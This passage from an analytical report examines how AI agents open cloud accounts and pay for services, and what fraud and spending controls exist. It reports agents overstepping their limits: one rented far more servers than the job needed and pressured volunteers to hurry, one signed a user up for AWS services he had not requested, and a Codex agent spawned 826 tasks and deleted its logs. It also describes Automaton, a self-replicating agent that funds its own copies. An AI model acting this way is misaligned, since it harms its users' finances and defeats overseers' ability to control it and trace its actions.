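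A provider in that position would have trouble recovering the loss from Stripe, even if it had relied on Stripe's attestation. In its standard agreement with providers, Stripe (2026) offers the service "as is", gives no warranty and accepts liability for damages only where the law requires it to. Providers must report a data breach connected with their own app to Stripe within 72 hours, but the agreement sets no deadline for Stripe to warn them about a hijacked user. Cloudflare may have privately negotiated better terms, as large partners often do.

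Cloudflare did not say in its announcement who would pay if another orchestrator vouched for the wrong person. Platforms gain users when signup is easy, so a platform has little financial reason to add checks if the provider absorbs the fraud losses. One remedy would be to make the platform repay the provider's losses from its bad accounts, perhaps up to the spending limit. That would also discourage platforms that can't afford the risk from becoming orchestrators, which may be desirable.

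### Changes since the launch

Stripe has added controls since April, though its command reference still labels Projects a developer preview. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna, who leads the product at Stripe, announced custom limits for individual providers, a combined view of spending, and separate credentials for development and live products. Agents start in the development environment, so their mistakes there should not affect the live product. Banna said the company still planned "deeper security primitives for agents that act autonomously".

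Cloudflare was slower to add a spending cap. In April it pointed users who wanted to raise the $100 limit to its budget alerts instead. In November, Cloudflare's *Introducing Spend Management* (2026) announced caps for Workers, the service that runs customers' code, and Durable Objects, which stores data alongside it, with more products to follow. Customers have to switch the caps on, so a developer who never opens the Cloudflare dashboard may not know they exist.

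Cloudflare also lets agents publish without an existing account or an orchestrator. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque introduced this in June 2026 in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. An agent adds one word to its usual publishing command, and Cloudflare gives it a temporary account, an API token and a link for its user. The user has 60 minutes to open the link and claim the account by signing up or logging in. Otherwise, Cloudflare deletes the account.

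If an agent tries to publish without a login, Cloudflare's tool prints a message explaining how to get a temporary account, so nobody has to tell the agent about the option beforehand. Chatterjee and his colleagues argue that agents working in the background have nobody there to click through a login page, and that a blocked agent may take its work to another host.

During the hour a temporary account lasts, nobody has vouched for the user and there may be no card to charge. An agent could presumably ask for another account when the first expires, unless Cloudflare notices the pattern. Temporary accounts have restrictions, and most of what agents publish through them is probably harmless test code. But a phishing page can do a lot of damage in an hour, and Cloudflare has to rely on abuse detection to find it in that time.

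## What cloud and payment companies have disclosed about agent customers

Stripe and Cloudflare built their protocol because they expect many customers to arrive through agents. Most companies that have published figures on agent activity sell services to agents, and they have more often counted databases or website updates than customers.

### The 80% figure

Neon, owned by the data and AI company Databricks, rents out databases that run on Postgres, a popular open-source database program. According to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), AI agents created 0.1% of Neon's new databases in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025. Their share of new branches rose from 0.1% to 97% over the same period. A branch is a separate working copy of a database that a developer or an agent can create in seconds to test a change, then delete. In October 2024, both shares were below 30%.

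Databricks had already given the 80% figure in May 2025, when it announced that it was buying Neon and said that agents created more than 80% of the service's databases, according to PYMNTS's *Databricks Boosts AI Agent Business With $1 Billion Neon Purchase*. So the share seems to have risen sharply between October 2024 and May 2025 and then stopped rising, unless the company changed how it counts. The company doesn't explain on its methodology page how Neon decides that an agent created a database. A database that a tool sets up whenever somebody asks it for an app would presumably count, and one created when a developer lets a coding assistant type a single command might count too.

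In its key findings, Databricks states that agents build 80% of databases, without limiting the figure to Neon, which makes the claim much broader. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) cautions that the company's data cannot be projected statistically to all enterprises. Databricks also has a commercial interest in this claim, because it markets Lakebase, which uses Neon's technology, as a database for agents.

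Even a perfect count of databases would be little help in estimating signups, because one account can hold a very large number of databases. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an app-building platform for a small app. The platform has one account with Neon, one contract and one means of payment. Its agent creates 1,000 databases, and Neon gains no new customers. Neon advertises this as a convenience, since the platform's users never have to sign up for an outside service. Agents at Replit, one such platform, were already creating thousands of databases a day when Neon described the partnership in 2025. Neon also cites a developer platform that runs more than 300,000 databases with a single engineer. In principle, a few dozen accounts, all opened by people, could produce the whole 80%.

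Branches inflate the count further. An agent may make a new branch every time it tries a change, so a single project can easily produce hundreds.

Under this arrangement, if somebody used one of those 1,000 apps to collect stolen passwords, Neon would know which platform had created the database but would probably have to ask the platform for the user's name.

### Supabase, Vercel and Railway

Neon's competitor Supabase announced a similar figure on 4 June, saying that "some sort of AI tool" launched more than 60% of its new databases (Supabase, 2026). That wording is broader than "agent" and could include an assistant that drafts a command for a person to run. Supabase published the figure along with news of a $500 million investment, to which Stripe contributed.

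Supabase also said that database launches had grown 600% in a year. If AI tools accounted for a little over 60% of the new total, launches it did not attribute to AI had also more than doubled. Yet in August its chief executive, Paul Copplestone, said that databases made by hand were "converging on zero". Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week* reports that remark and his admission that exact attribution to AI is hard to define. People may have been launching more databases while their share fell, or Supabase's count may miss many that AI tools made. An outside estimate, in Sacra's *Supabase*, is that coding agents created roughly 70% of the four to five million databases Supabase launched each month in the autumn.

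Supabase has the same problem with platforms as Neon. It sells a version of its service to companies that make app builders, and PYMNTS's *Supabase Raises $500 Million as AI Agents Spark Database Explosion* says the number of customers for that version grew 370% in six months. Each of these customers can launch databases for thousands of users who have no Supabase account.

In June 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites, said that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. A deployment is one published version of a project, including test versions, so an active team may make dozens in a day. Vercel gave the figure at its annual conference, where it was launching products for agents. In September it still put the share at "more than 50%", in a post that doesn't explain how it recognises an agent.

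Agents' share of deployments can overstate their share of customers, because agents work fast. Teams that use Claude deploy 7.5 times as often as others, according to a newsletter from the venture capital firm Notable Capital. If 12 of 100 teams left all their deployments to agents and worked at that higher rate, they would make 90 deployments in the time the other 88 teams made 88. Agents would then make about half of all deployments while working for only about an eighth of the customers, and people might have opened every account.

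Jake Cooper, the founder of Railway, another hosting company, said in Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast from May 2026, that the company had three million users and was adding about 100,000 a week. Signups are a relevant measure, but this count doesn't separate agents from people.

### Stolen computing

Stripe sees signups at many companies because businesses use its fraud-detection product, Radar, to screen new accounts. Much of the abuse it described at AI companies in 2026 was multi-account abuse, in which one person opens many accounts to claim the same free offer repeatedly or to spread the use of stolen cards across them.

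Stripe has given several answers about how common this is. Emily Glassberg Sands, its head of data and AI, gave one in an April interview with the media company Every. Samuel Bakouch, who manages Stripe's fraud products, gave another at the company's conference that month, in *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, and a third in May, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*. Two more appear on a Stripe product page and in Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*.

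| Share at AI companies | What Stripe was counting | Where |
|---|---|---|
| About 7% | Signups by multi-account abusers | Every, April |
| 14% | New accounts suspected of multi-account abuse | Stripe conference, April |
| More than 1 in 6 | Signups linked to multi-account abuse | Bakouch, May |
| 1 in 6 | Registrations by bad actors Stripe already knew | Stripe product page |
| 1 in 6 | Attempted signups by a bad actor | Subscription Insider |

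Stripe's figures range from 7% to 17%. They may differ because they cover different things: suspected accounts, accounts linked to earlier abuse, and attempted signups, which may never become accounts. Stripe has not reconciled them. The figures also measure accounts rather than people, which matters because a few people open so many. Bakouch told the conference about one user who had created more than 86,000 accounts at an AI company without making a legitimate payment.

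The trend is also hard to measure. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, reported in March that Stripe's models had detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials between November 2025 and February 2026. Sands said such abuse had quadrupled in six months, and Subscription Insider quotes Stripe as saying that it had more than doubled in six months. All three accounts describe a rapid rise. But detections also increase when the detector improves, and Stripe was introducing a new model for free trials at the time. Stripe was also selling that model, and when the interviewer asked what a worried company should do, Sands recommended Radar's most expensive plan.

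The money involved helps explain why signup checks struggle to stop fraud. Lin and Wang estimate that blocking 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies saved $4.4 million in computing, or $8 a trial. At one large AI company that Sands described, each trial used $25 of computing. The phone codes in the Cambridge study cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, so a fraudster could get free computing worth 30 to 100 times the price of a code.

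Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used to offer trials without requiring a card, and the computing for them came to cost about as much as it spent on some groups of paying customers, or more. Jacob Witt, who works on growth there, said at Stripe's conference that the company began requiring a card and lost few genuine customers as a result. The card requirement wasn't enough, and Cursor eventually stopped offering trials but kept a free plan that allows only a few requests. Some attackers have since bypassed the signup page by getting invited to a paying customer's team and then inviting large numbers of bots, which use computing from the customer's account.

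Witt said that people take this computing to resell it. It would also be useful to an agent trying to support itself. The hypothetical self-copying agent described earlier spends $48 a day, which two $25 trials or six $8 trials would cover if it could use the trial credit for its own work. Nothing Stripe has said shows that agents are doing this.

None of Stripe's figures separates agents from people. An agent that opens one account for its principal and pays the bill would not appear in the abuse figures, while a person running an ordinary script could appear thousands of times. Bakouch said fraudsters now use generative AI to invent convincing signup details, but in that case the customer is a person using AI as a tool. Free computing attracted abuse well before agents could sign up for anything. Cooper said in Latent Space that Railway's free tier drew cryptocurrency miners during its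 boom in 2022 and 2023, when the company was losing about $500,000 a month on revenue of perhaps $50,000.

Stripe now scores each purchase made through its checkout page on how likely it is that a malicious bot made it. Bakouch says the score should help sellers block such bots without turning away legitimate agents, but gives no number for either group. Alarming fraud figures help Stripe sell Radar, but Stripe also wants sellers to accept purchases by agents, and a high fraud rate for agents would make that harder.

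### Figures that would settle more

The figures above don't show what share of new accounts agents opened or how fraud among agents compares with fraud among people, which is the information that matters most for judging the risk.

Outsiders can compare fraud rates for agents and people only if a provider publishes both the number of accounts agents opened and the number of those it closed for fraud. For example, a host might get 100,000 signups in a week, as Railway does, and later close 5,000 of those accounts for fraud, including 500 that agents had opened. If agents opened 10,000 accounts that week, the host closed 5% of them, the same rate as for people. If they opened only 1,000, it closed half.

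It would help to know how many agent accounts had a principal whom the provider, a bank or an orchestrator could identify. A host with 10,000 agent customers and a known cardholder behind each one has a fairly ordinary fraud problem. If the host could not identify anyone behind 200 of them, those 200 would deserve most of the attention.

Data on how long abusive accounts stay open would be more useful for understanding autonomous replication. In the earlier illustration, the copies multiplied when providers closed 5% of accounts a day and died out at 12%. Without that data, outsiders can't tell which rate is more realistic. Each provider would have to publish its own figures, since an industry average would hide the lenient providers. The figures would be more useful if they separated accounts that pay by card, accounts that pay in cryptocurrency, and accounts that have never paid.

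Outsiders also need to know how often providers shut out honest customers. Bakouch told the conference that Stripe's models flag 155,000 fraudulent free trials a day with 95% precision, meaning 95% of flagged trials are abusive. If both numbers describe the same trials, the models wrongly flag about 7,750 a day. Not every business blocks the trials Stripe flags. Stripe did not say in its talk or blog posts how many people appealed or got their access back.

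These mistakes may affect customers who use agents more often than other customers. Fraud systems look for virtual cards as one sign of fraud. These are card numbers that a bank or payment company issues for limited use, sometimes for a single purchase, and a careful principal might well give one to an agent. Sands told Every that virtual cards account for about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies, so a business that blocks them all turns away many good customers.

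Some of these numbers would be hard to produce. A provider often can't tell whether an agent filled in an ordinary signup form, and it may not want fraudsters to learn how quickly it catches them. Accounts opened through a route built for agents are much easier to count. Stripe's own tool handles every account opened through Stripe Projects, and Cloudflare issues each of its temporary accounts in response to a particular command. Stripe's page for Projects lists many endorsements, including one from Vercel's chief executive that "your customer is increasingly the agent", but doesn't give the number of accounts opened. Some developers type the commands themselves, so a total would overstate how many accounts agents had opened. Stripe could still publish that total alongside the number of those accounts that providers later closed for abuse.

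## A $6,531 cloud bill, and the ways to limit what an agent spends

Stripe's abuse figures leave out customers whose own agents overspend, because the account is genuine and the card belongs to the person who opened it. In one such case, in May 2026, an agent rented servers from AWS for a project on a hobby network called DN42. A day later the person running it, known only by the username JertLinc, reported a bill of $6,531.30.

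The fullest account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) by Lan Tian, a DN42 member who had no part in running the agent. JertLinc's account comes from messages to the group.

### A plan to scan DN42

DN42's members link their machines over encrypted connections and practise running a network with the routing methods that internet companies use. On 9 May the agent asked the group's volunteers to register it. It wrote that its instructions did not let it write code in git repositories, the shared folders where DN42 keeps its register. It had until the following week, when the AWS key JertLinc had given it would expire.

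The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. JertLinc agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance. The agent then filed a proper request with a plan to scan DN42's address range every hour, at 100 gigabits per second, to index the network.

Scans are fairly common on DN42. Lan Tian explains that members usually announce them on a mailing list, let others opt out and keep the rate reasonable. Many members run small rented servers with connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, but the agent was planning to send 100 to 1,000 times as much traffic as one of these servers could receive.

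The scan was also impossible because the range contains about 2¹²⁰ addresses. One member estimated that checking a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses at full speed would take on the order of a thousand years, and the range contains about 72 quadrillion such blocks.

The agent rented powerful servers anyway. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) lists five m8g.12xlarge machines, load balancers (which spread traffic between servers) and some smaller services. The agent set them up from a template, then reapplied it several times, which created duplicates. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough for the work.

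The agent then tried to hurry the volunteers by telling them that its servers were "consuming credits with each passing hour". Members instead decided to waste as much of its money as they could. They asked it to work out how long the scan would take, sent it to a page of computer-generated nonsense (which it recognised as nonsense), and got it to build a website listing each member's "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level".

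After about 24 hours, JertLinc noticed the card charges and stopped the agent. "The cost too high and much charges on card", JertLinc wrote to the volunteers. JertLinc asked them to approve the registration anyway and promised a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key. The next day, someone using the same name asked the group for donations in cryptocurrency. JertLinc argued that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. The members refused, and DN42 adopted a rule that only real people may take part. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894.

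Both totals come from JertLinc, who was asking for money when the first was reported, and some readers wondered whether the episode was staged. But the agent's requests were public, and someone inventing a bill to collect donations would have had little reason to report later that AWS had cut it by 71%.

### Where the money could have gone

The five servers account for very little of the bill. Each was an m8g.12xlarge, which AWS lists with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit network connection. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* gives $8.617 an hour for a machine four times as large, at an American data centre. AWS prices this family in proportion to size, as the rate for a much smaller model in Vantage's *m8g.large* confirms, so each server would have cost about $2.15 an hour. Running all five for 24 hours would have cost $258.51, or 4% of the $6,531.30 bill.

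Duplicate servers could account for more of the bill. For servers alone to reach the full amount, about 126 would have had to run all day, or 25 copies of the original five. One DN42 member complained of "30 aws servers". If that was a literal count, the servers cost at most $1,551 for the day, which leaves almost $5,000 unexplained.

Outgoing data is the other likely source, because AWS charges for it separately. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, lists the price in most US regions as $0.09 per gigabyte, falling to $0.085 and then $0.07 as the month's total rises. At those rates, the $6,273 not explained by the five servers would cover about 78 terabytes. The agent could have sent that much in under two hours at the planned 100 gigabits per second, or in about 17 hours at a tenth of that speed.

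The agent probably did not send this data as part of its scan, since DN42 had not yet let it in. But Lan Tian describes an effort by members to waste its outgoing traffic, so strangers may have caused some of the bill. Strangers can also run up a bill when no agent is involved. Willison (2024) describes a customer whose AWS storage folder happened to have a name that a popular program used as a placeholder. The folder received 100 million requests in a day, and AWS charged for them, then refunded the customer "as an exception". If the customer is an agent, strangers can also persuade it to spend money.

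### Why the account checks did not help

JertLinc was a paying AWS customer, and the agent used a key that JertLinc had given it. The card check worked as intended, since the charges went through. If AWS had also asked for a passport and a live photograph when JertLinc opened the account, JertLinc could have supplied both, and the agent would have run up the same bill.

Abuse detection might have flagged the sudden burst of large machines, but a legitimate customer's product launch can look the same. AWS's quotas for new customers might have blocked an order for 240 virtual processors, so the account presumably had higher quotas by then.

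The key would have expired within about a week, which would have limited the spending, but a week at the same daily rate would have cost more than $45,000.

AWS knew whose key it was and whom to bill. DN42's members, who would have received the traffic, knew only a username and an address at Proton Mail, a private email service. A better identity check at AWS would not have helped them unless AWS had been willing to share the name.

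### Other bills nobody asked for

*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports a smaller case. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it, but also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested. The article, which is about a Solo.io product that monitors agents, gives little detail about the incident. If Posta already had an AWS account, the agent could have switched on new services with a login or key it found on his machine, and AWS would have seen an existing customer buying more. If he did not, the agent must also have found a means of payment.

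*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports a much larger case. On 10 July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check the interface of one part of a product. Codex started 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model, and worked on login systems, audits and release preparations, all without needing the user's confirmation. The user had set no spending cap or alert, and the estimated cost was $78,000.

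The $78,000 estimate is uncertain. The agent deleted most of its logs, so its actions are hard to reconstruct. Cross also reports that 104 of the tasks recorded a total of 147.9 billion tokens. Even if the other 722 tasks used none, $78,000 would be 53 cents per million tokens, compared with the $2 per million that Moonshot charges for input to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of the tokens may have been text the model had already processed, for which AI companies usually charge less, or the counters may have been wrong. No other account of the incident has confirmed the estimate.

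InfoQ describes another AWS case, in which attackers ran up the bill of a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month. They took an access key from one of the agency's servers and used it to run Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. After one day, the agency owed $14,000. Its own chatbot should have cost less than $100, but the key gave access to every model on Bedrock. Stolen access to a good AI model can be resold at once, whereas a thief who mines cryptocurrency has to set up machines and keep them hidden for days.

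A provider cannot find unintended spending by looking for large bills, because some customers intend to spend that much. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer who meant to run his coding agents on that scale. Only the customer knows how much is too much, so the customer has to set the limit and the provider has to be able to enforce it.

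### Running the DN42 bill through each control

Suppose JertLinc had been willing to lose $100 and had set each of the usual controls at that amount. If the $6,531 built up evenly, at $272 an hour, the agent would have passed $100 after 22 minutes.

| Control, set at $100 | Likely DN42 bill | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Alert based on billing data | Most or all of $6,531 | An occasional email |
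| Alert when a large server starts | About $2,200 if JertLinc sleeps for eight hours | False alarms, some at night |
| Hard cap with live metering | About $100 | Work stops at the cap, perhaps at a bad moment |
| Prepaid balance with live metering | About $100 | Money tied up, and service stops at zero |
| Single-use card with a $100 limit | Up to $6,531, mostly unpaid | Failed payments, and some providers refuse such cards |
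| Approval for anything above $100 | Nothing if JertLinc refuses, all of it if not | Waiting and interruptions |

**Alerts.** AWS's budget tool uses billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so a budget alert set at $100 could have arrived after the agent had run up the whole $6,531. Customers can also attach an action to a budget, such as blocking new purchases, but the action depends on the same data.

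Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends alerts on events instead. AWS records a server launch within minutes, well before the cost appears. If JertLinc had responded half an hour after the first launch, the five servers would have cost about $5. This approach depends on someone being awake to read the alert and knowing that a message about an m8g.12xlarge signals a problem.

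**Hard caps.** A cap works only if the provider, or software in front of it, checks the budget before the agent spends. Aident AI's *AI Agent Cost Guardrails* advises checking the budget immediately before every paid request and setting the money aside first. That suits calls to an AI model, because each call has a maximum price. Server time is harder to cap because a running machine keeps costing money without making further requests. Software could set aside an hour's rent at a time, $10.77 for the five servers, and refuse to renew when the $100 ran out. It would have to do the same for outgoing data, which at 100 gigabits per second could cost about $3,900 in an hour.

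A hard cap blocks useful spending as well as waste. If a small shop's website suddenly becomes popular, the cap may take it offline on the best sales day of the year. A user can reduce this risk by giving the agent its own account for experiments and keeping the shop in another.

Limits on what the agent may rent are a cruder substitute, but AWS can enforce them immediately. Schmidt suggests blocking expensive server types in any account an agent uses. Five of the smaller m8g.large machines would have cost $10.77 a day instead of $10.77 an hour. But such a rule would not have limited the number of servers, and even an m8g.large can send data at up to 12.5 gigabits per second in bursts. If outgoing data made up most of the DN42 bill, blocking large servers might have saved much less than it appears.

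**Prepaid balances.** A host that takes $100 in advance and turns everything off at zero gives the same protection as a hard cap. It also avoids disputes over the bill, since the host already has the money. This protection ends if the user turns on automatic top-ups, as a busy user probably will after the first interruption. The host also has to measure use quickly. If its records are a day behind, as AWS's can be, the balance could fall thousands of dollars below zero before anyone notices.

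**Single-use cards.** A virtual card with its own limit works well when the customer pays before receiving anything. An agent with a $100 card cannot buy a $300 domain. AWS normally charges after use, though, so a limited card would have capped only how much AWS could collect, and JertLinc would still have owed the rest. AWS might have written off much of that, since it voluntarily waived $4,637 of the real bill. A strictly single-use number also works poorly for server rental, because the host expects to charge the same card again next month.

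A rule that a person must approve anything above $100 has to specify a period when the agent is renting servers. The five machines cost $10.77 an hour, which is below the threshold, but $7,863 a month, which is far above it. The rule has to use the monthly cost or, better still, require the agent to say when it will turn the machines off.

It is uncertain whether JertLinc would have refused. JertLinc had already agreed to the agent's request to go ahead with the registration, apparently without asking what it would cost. Approval also works badly against many small purchases. The 826 Codex tasks cost $94 each on average, so most of them might have fallen below a $100 approval threshold. Applying that threshold to the running total would have caught them after the first or second task.

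A small prepaid balance at a host that meters use in real time would have been the best of these choices for an experiment like JertLinc's, with an alert for new servers as a backup. Stripe's default limit of $100 a month per provider comes close, although the provider decides what keeps running after the limit is reached. AWS customers have to assemble something similar from separate tools. Magnus Eriksson, a former AWS employee quoted by InfoQ, would like AWS to make its billing at least "semi realtime", which would improve most of the controls in the table.

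### Signed permission to pay

Spending limits do not record what the user wanted. If an agent with a $100 limit buys a $40 server, the bank can see that the purchase fits the limit, but not whether anybody asked for a server. A mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what a person has allowed an agent to buy, is meant to fill that gap. The person's phone or computer signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed it and that the text has not changed since.

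Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its first version has three kinds of mandate. A cart mandate covers an exact purchase that the user has seen. An intent mandate covers purchases the agent may make later, when the user is absent. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

Suppose a developer needs a small server for a week of tests, and a hosting company that supports AP2 charges the same as AWS's m8g.large, $0.08976 an hour. The purchase would go like this:

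1. She tells her agent what she needs, and the agent asks the host for an offer.
2. The host returns a cart with one server for 168 hours at $15.08, and signs it. The signature commits the host to the price.
3. Her phone shows her the cart. She approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone adds her signature. This is the cart mandate.
4. The agent asks the company that stores her card details, such as a digital wallet, for a means of payment.
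5. The host's payment company sends the charge to her bank with the payment mandate, and the bank approves or declines it.
6. The host starts the server and keeps the signed cart in case of a dispute.

If she wants the agent to buy the server overnight, when prices might be lower, she signs an intent mandate before she goes to bed. It could allow the agent to rent one small server before Friday, for up to a week and no more than $20. The agent shows the mandate to the host along with its order. If the host doubts that the order fits the mandate, it can require her to confirm the order herself. That protects both of them but defeats the purpose of letting the agent shop at night.

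The two card networks set out to solve different problems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, mainly helps sellers tell shopping agents from hostile bots. The agent signs its web requests, and the seller checks the signature against a list of Visa-approved agents. Visa handles the user's spending limits and instructions in a separate service, Visa Intelligent Commerce.

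Under Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers an agent and issues an "agentic token", a substitute card number tied to that agent and to the permissions the cardholder has given it. The bank can then see that an agent made a purchase, and can decline any purchase outside those permissions.

Neither network's scheme would have changed much for JertLinc. AWS did not need Visa to confirm that the agent was genuine, because the agent had a valid key. A Mastercard token with a $100 limit would have had the same weakness as a virtual card, since AWS bills customers after supplying the computing.

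### What a signature settles

The mandates are most useful when buyer and seller disagree about what the buyer agreed to. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the prompt asked for superseal.club and the agent registered superseal.cc. If the user had signed a cart that named superseal.cc, the seller would have good evidence that she approved it, even if she had not read it carefully. If she had signed only an intent mandate for superseal.club, that mandate would support her, because the order did not match it. The agent's maker might then have to answer for the mistake.

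A signature proves less about the person, because it shows only that somebody used her key. A fingerprint check makes it likely that she was there, but a thief with her unlocked phone, or malicious software that shows her one cart and signs another, could still produce a valid mandate. The card networks' rules and the contracts between the companies determine who pays, with the signed cart serving only as evidence.

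A signed mandate also cannot show that the purchase was sensible. JertLinc's agent was attempting something impossible with servers far too large for the job, and it could have explained the plan in confident, well-organised prose. If JertLinc had signed a cart for the five servers, the signature would have been valid. It would have weakened JertLinc's argument that the agent's mistake called for a refund, and might have made AWS less willing to reduce the bill. Mandates will probably protect sellers at least as much as users, especially when the permission is vague. An intent mandate to rent "whatever is needed to index the network" would have covered almost anything the agent did.

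### No fixed basket

Server time fits these schemes poorly because the buyer often does not know the total in advance. A cart for one day of JertLinc's five servers would have correctly listed $258.51 in charges but left out 96% of the bill.

A host could sell computing in blocks, such as 168 hours with 500 gigabytes of outgoing data, and stop service when either runs out. It could also place a hold for a maximum amount and then charge for what the customer used, as many petrol stations do with cards. For example, a mandate could authorise up to $100 and make the host responsible for anything above it. Both methods have the problems of a hard cap, because the host must measure use live and cut the customer off. A signed maximum would at least make clear who bears the loss if the host is slow, unlike an alert or an ordinary card limit.

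A signed document also cannot keep a running total of repeated orders. If an intent mandate allows up to $100 and the agent shows it to 20 hosts, each host sees a valid permission for $100. Somebody has to add up the purchases. The bank or the company that stores the card details is best placed to do it because every charge passes through them, but even they would see nothing until a host asked for money.

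JertLinc's agent never went through a checkout, because it had a key to an account with a card already on file and could start each new server with one command. A mandate would apply only if AWS required one when a customer starts a server, as well as when the customer adds a card. Businesses routinely start servers automatically, so AWS would need to let them sign a broad permission once, and the agent's users would be tempted to do the same.

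### How far the schemes have spread

Google launched AP2 with support from more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Mastercard planned to make Agent Pay available to all its US cardholders by the end of 2025. But cardholders who can use a scheme may never do so, and early counts of real purchases were small. Visa said in December 2025 that agents had completed hundreds of transactions with its partners, and it expected millions of consumers to buy things through agents by the end of 2026. Those figures are a year old, and use can grow quickly once networks enable a scheme.

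The early examples were mostly about shopping, such as Google's running shoes and concert tickets, which have a price, a seller and a moment of purchase. Cloud computing has instead come to use a card on file, a secret key and, at Stripe, a monthly limit. A mandate could supply the proof of approval that Stripe's sample requests for platforms lack, and it would fit best for fixed-price purchases such as a domain name.

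## Conway's Automaton: servers rented with digital dollars and no identity check

A payment card, even a virtual one with a $100 limit, can be traced to someone a bank has identified. In February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen released Automaton, an agent that needs no card. Automaton, which comes from Wen's project Conway Research, pays for a server and access to an AI model from its own cryptocurrency wallet. It stops when the money runs out, and it can pay for a copy of itself if it has enough to spare.

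Wen announced Automaton as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. The software has parts meant for each of these, but it is much less clear whether any agent has earned enough to keep itself running.

### From setup to first copy

Anyone can download the agent's code, and Conway Research's *Automaton* describes how it works. When a person first starts the program, it creates a wallet on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public payment ledger that many computers maintain together). The wallet has an address for receiving money and a secret key for signing payments. The program signs a message with that key to get an API token for Conway Cloud, Wen's hosting service. The person then enters a name, a first instruction (such as to build and sell small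 websites), and a cryptocurrency address for the agent's creator.

From then on the agent runs in a loop. Its software sends the model a description of the agent's situation, including its balance, and the model picks an action, such as running a command or registering a domain. The software carries out the action and sends back the result. The agent uses a leading model while it has plenty of credit. As the credit falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops optional tasks, then does little except look for income. It stops when the credit reaches zero.

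To copy itself, the agent rents a second server, puts money in a new wallet for the copy, writes the copy's first instruction and starts it. The agent can also edit its own code, apart from a few protected files. One of these contains three rules. They forbid harm, theft and spam, and tell the agent to accept "death" rather than break the first rule. But the rules work only as far as the model follows them, and a person who downloads the code can delete them.

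Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* points out that none of Automaton's components was new. Agents already had wallets, and OpenClaw already woke its agents at intervals to look for work. Wen combined these parts and made an agent's survival depend on its income. Automaton may not have been the first of its kind either. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) had already studied Spore.fun, a blockchain experiment with "sovereign" agents that were supposed to reproduce and evolve.

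Copying, Automaton's best-known feature, may not have worked in the first weeks, while people were arguing about it. On 20 February the project added safety rules that the software checks before each action. A contributor's draft guide to the code, Conway Research's *CLAUDE.md*, reports that these rules stopped every agent that tried to join a public directory of agents. The contributor suspected that the rules blocked all actions marked "dangerous", including starting and funding a copy. The draft proposed letting agents join the directory but continuing to block copying.

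### Paying by web request

Conway's agents pay through x402, a protocol backed by organizations much larger than Conway. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced it in May 2025. Coinbase and Cloudflare later set up a foundation for it, as Cloudflare announced in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. In July 2026, x402 moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open technical projects.

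Suppose an agent wants a small server for a day and the host charges 17 cents. The purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the host an ordinary web request for the server.
2. The host replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", which web standards have reserved since the 1990s and few sites ever used. The reply states the price, the token the host accepts and the address to pay.
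3. The agent signs an authorization to transfer exactly 17 cents in USDC, a stablecoin worth one US dollar. No money moves yet. The signature covers the amount, the recipient, a deadline and a one-time number, so nobody can raise the sum or use the authorization twice.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorization attached.
5. The host passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks whether it is valid.
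6. The facilitator submits it to the blockchain, and the USDC moves from the agent's wallet to the host's.
7. The host starts the server and sends the agent the login details.

The last two steps, settlement and delivery, can come in either order. *A402* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes settlement first and identifies a drawback, which is that the buyer pays before seeing any result. Developer guidance from Monad, another blockchain, has the seller deliver after the check and then settle, risking that the buyer's wallet is empty by then. Neither risk is large for 17 cents of server time. But a buyer who gets nothing has no bank to complain to, and *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) is one of several proposals for adding refunds.

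*A402* reports that x402 handled more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months. The average payment was about 24 cents, too small for card fees to make much sense. The total covers every kind of purchase, so it doesn't show how many agents rented servers.

### What the host no longer asks for

Conway Research advertises its cloud with the phrase "No human account setup required". The agent still has a kind of account, with an API token and a credit balance, but the account is tied to a wallet.

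| Step | AWS | Conway Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Email code | Required | None |
| Phone code | Required | None |
| CAPTCHA | Possible | None |
| Means of payment | Card, with matching billing address | USDC from any wallet |
| API token | Available after signup | Issued for a wallet's signature |
| First limit on spending | Quotas for new customers | The money in the wallet |

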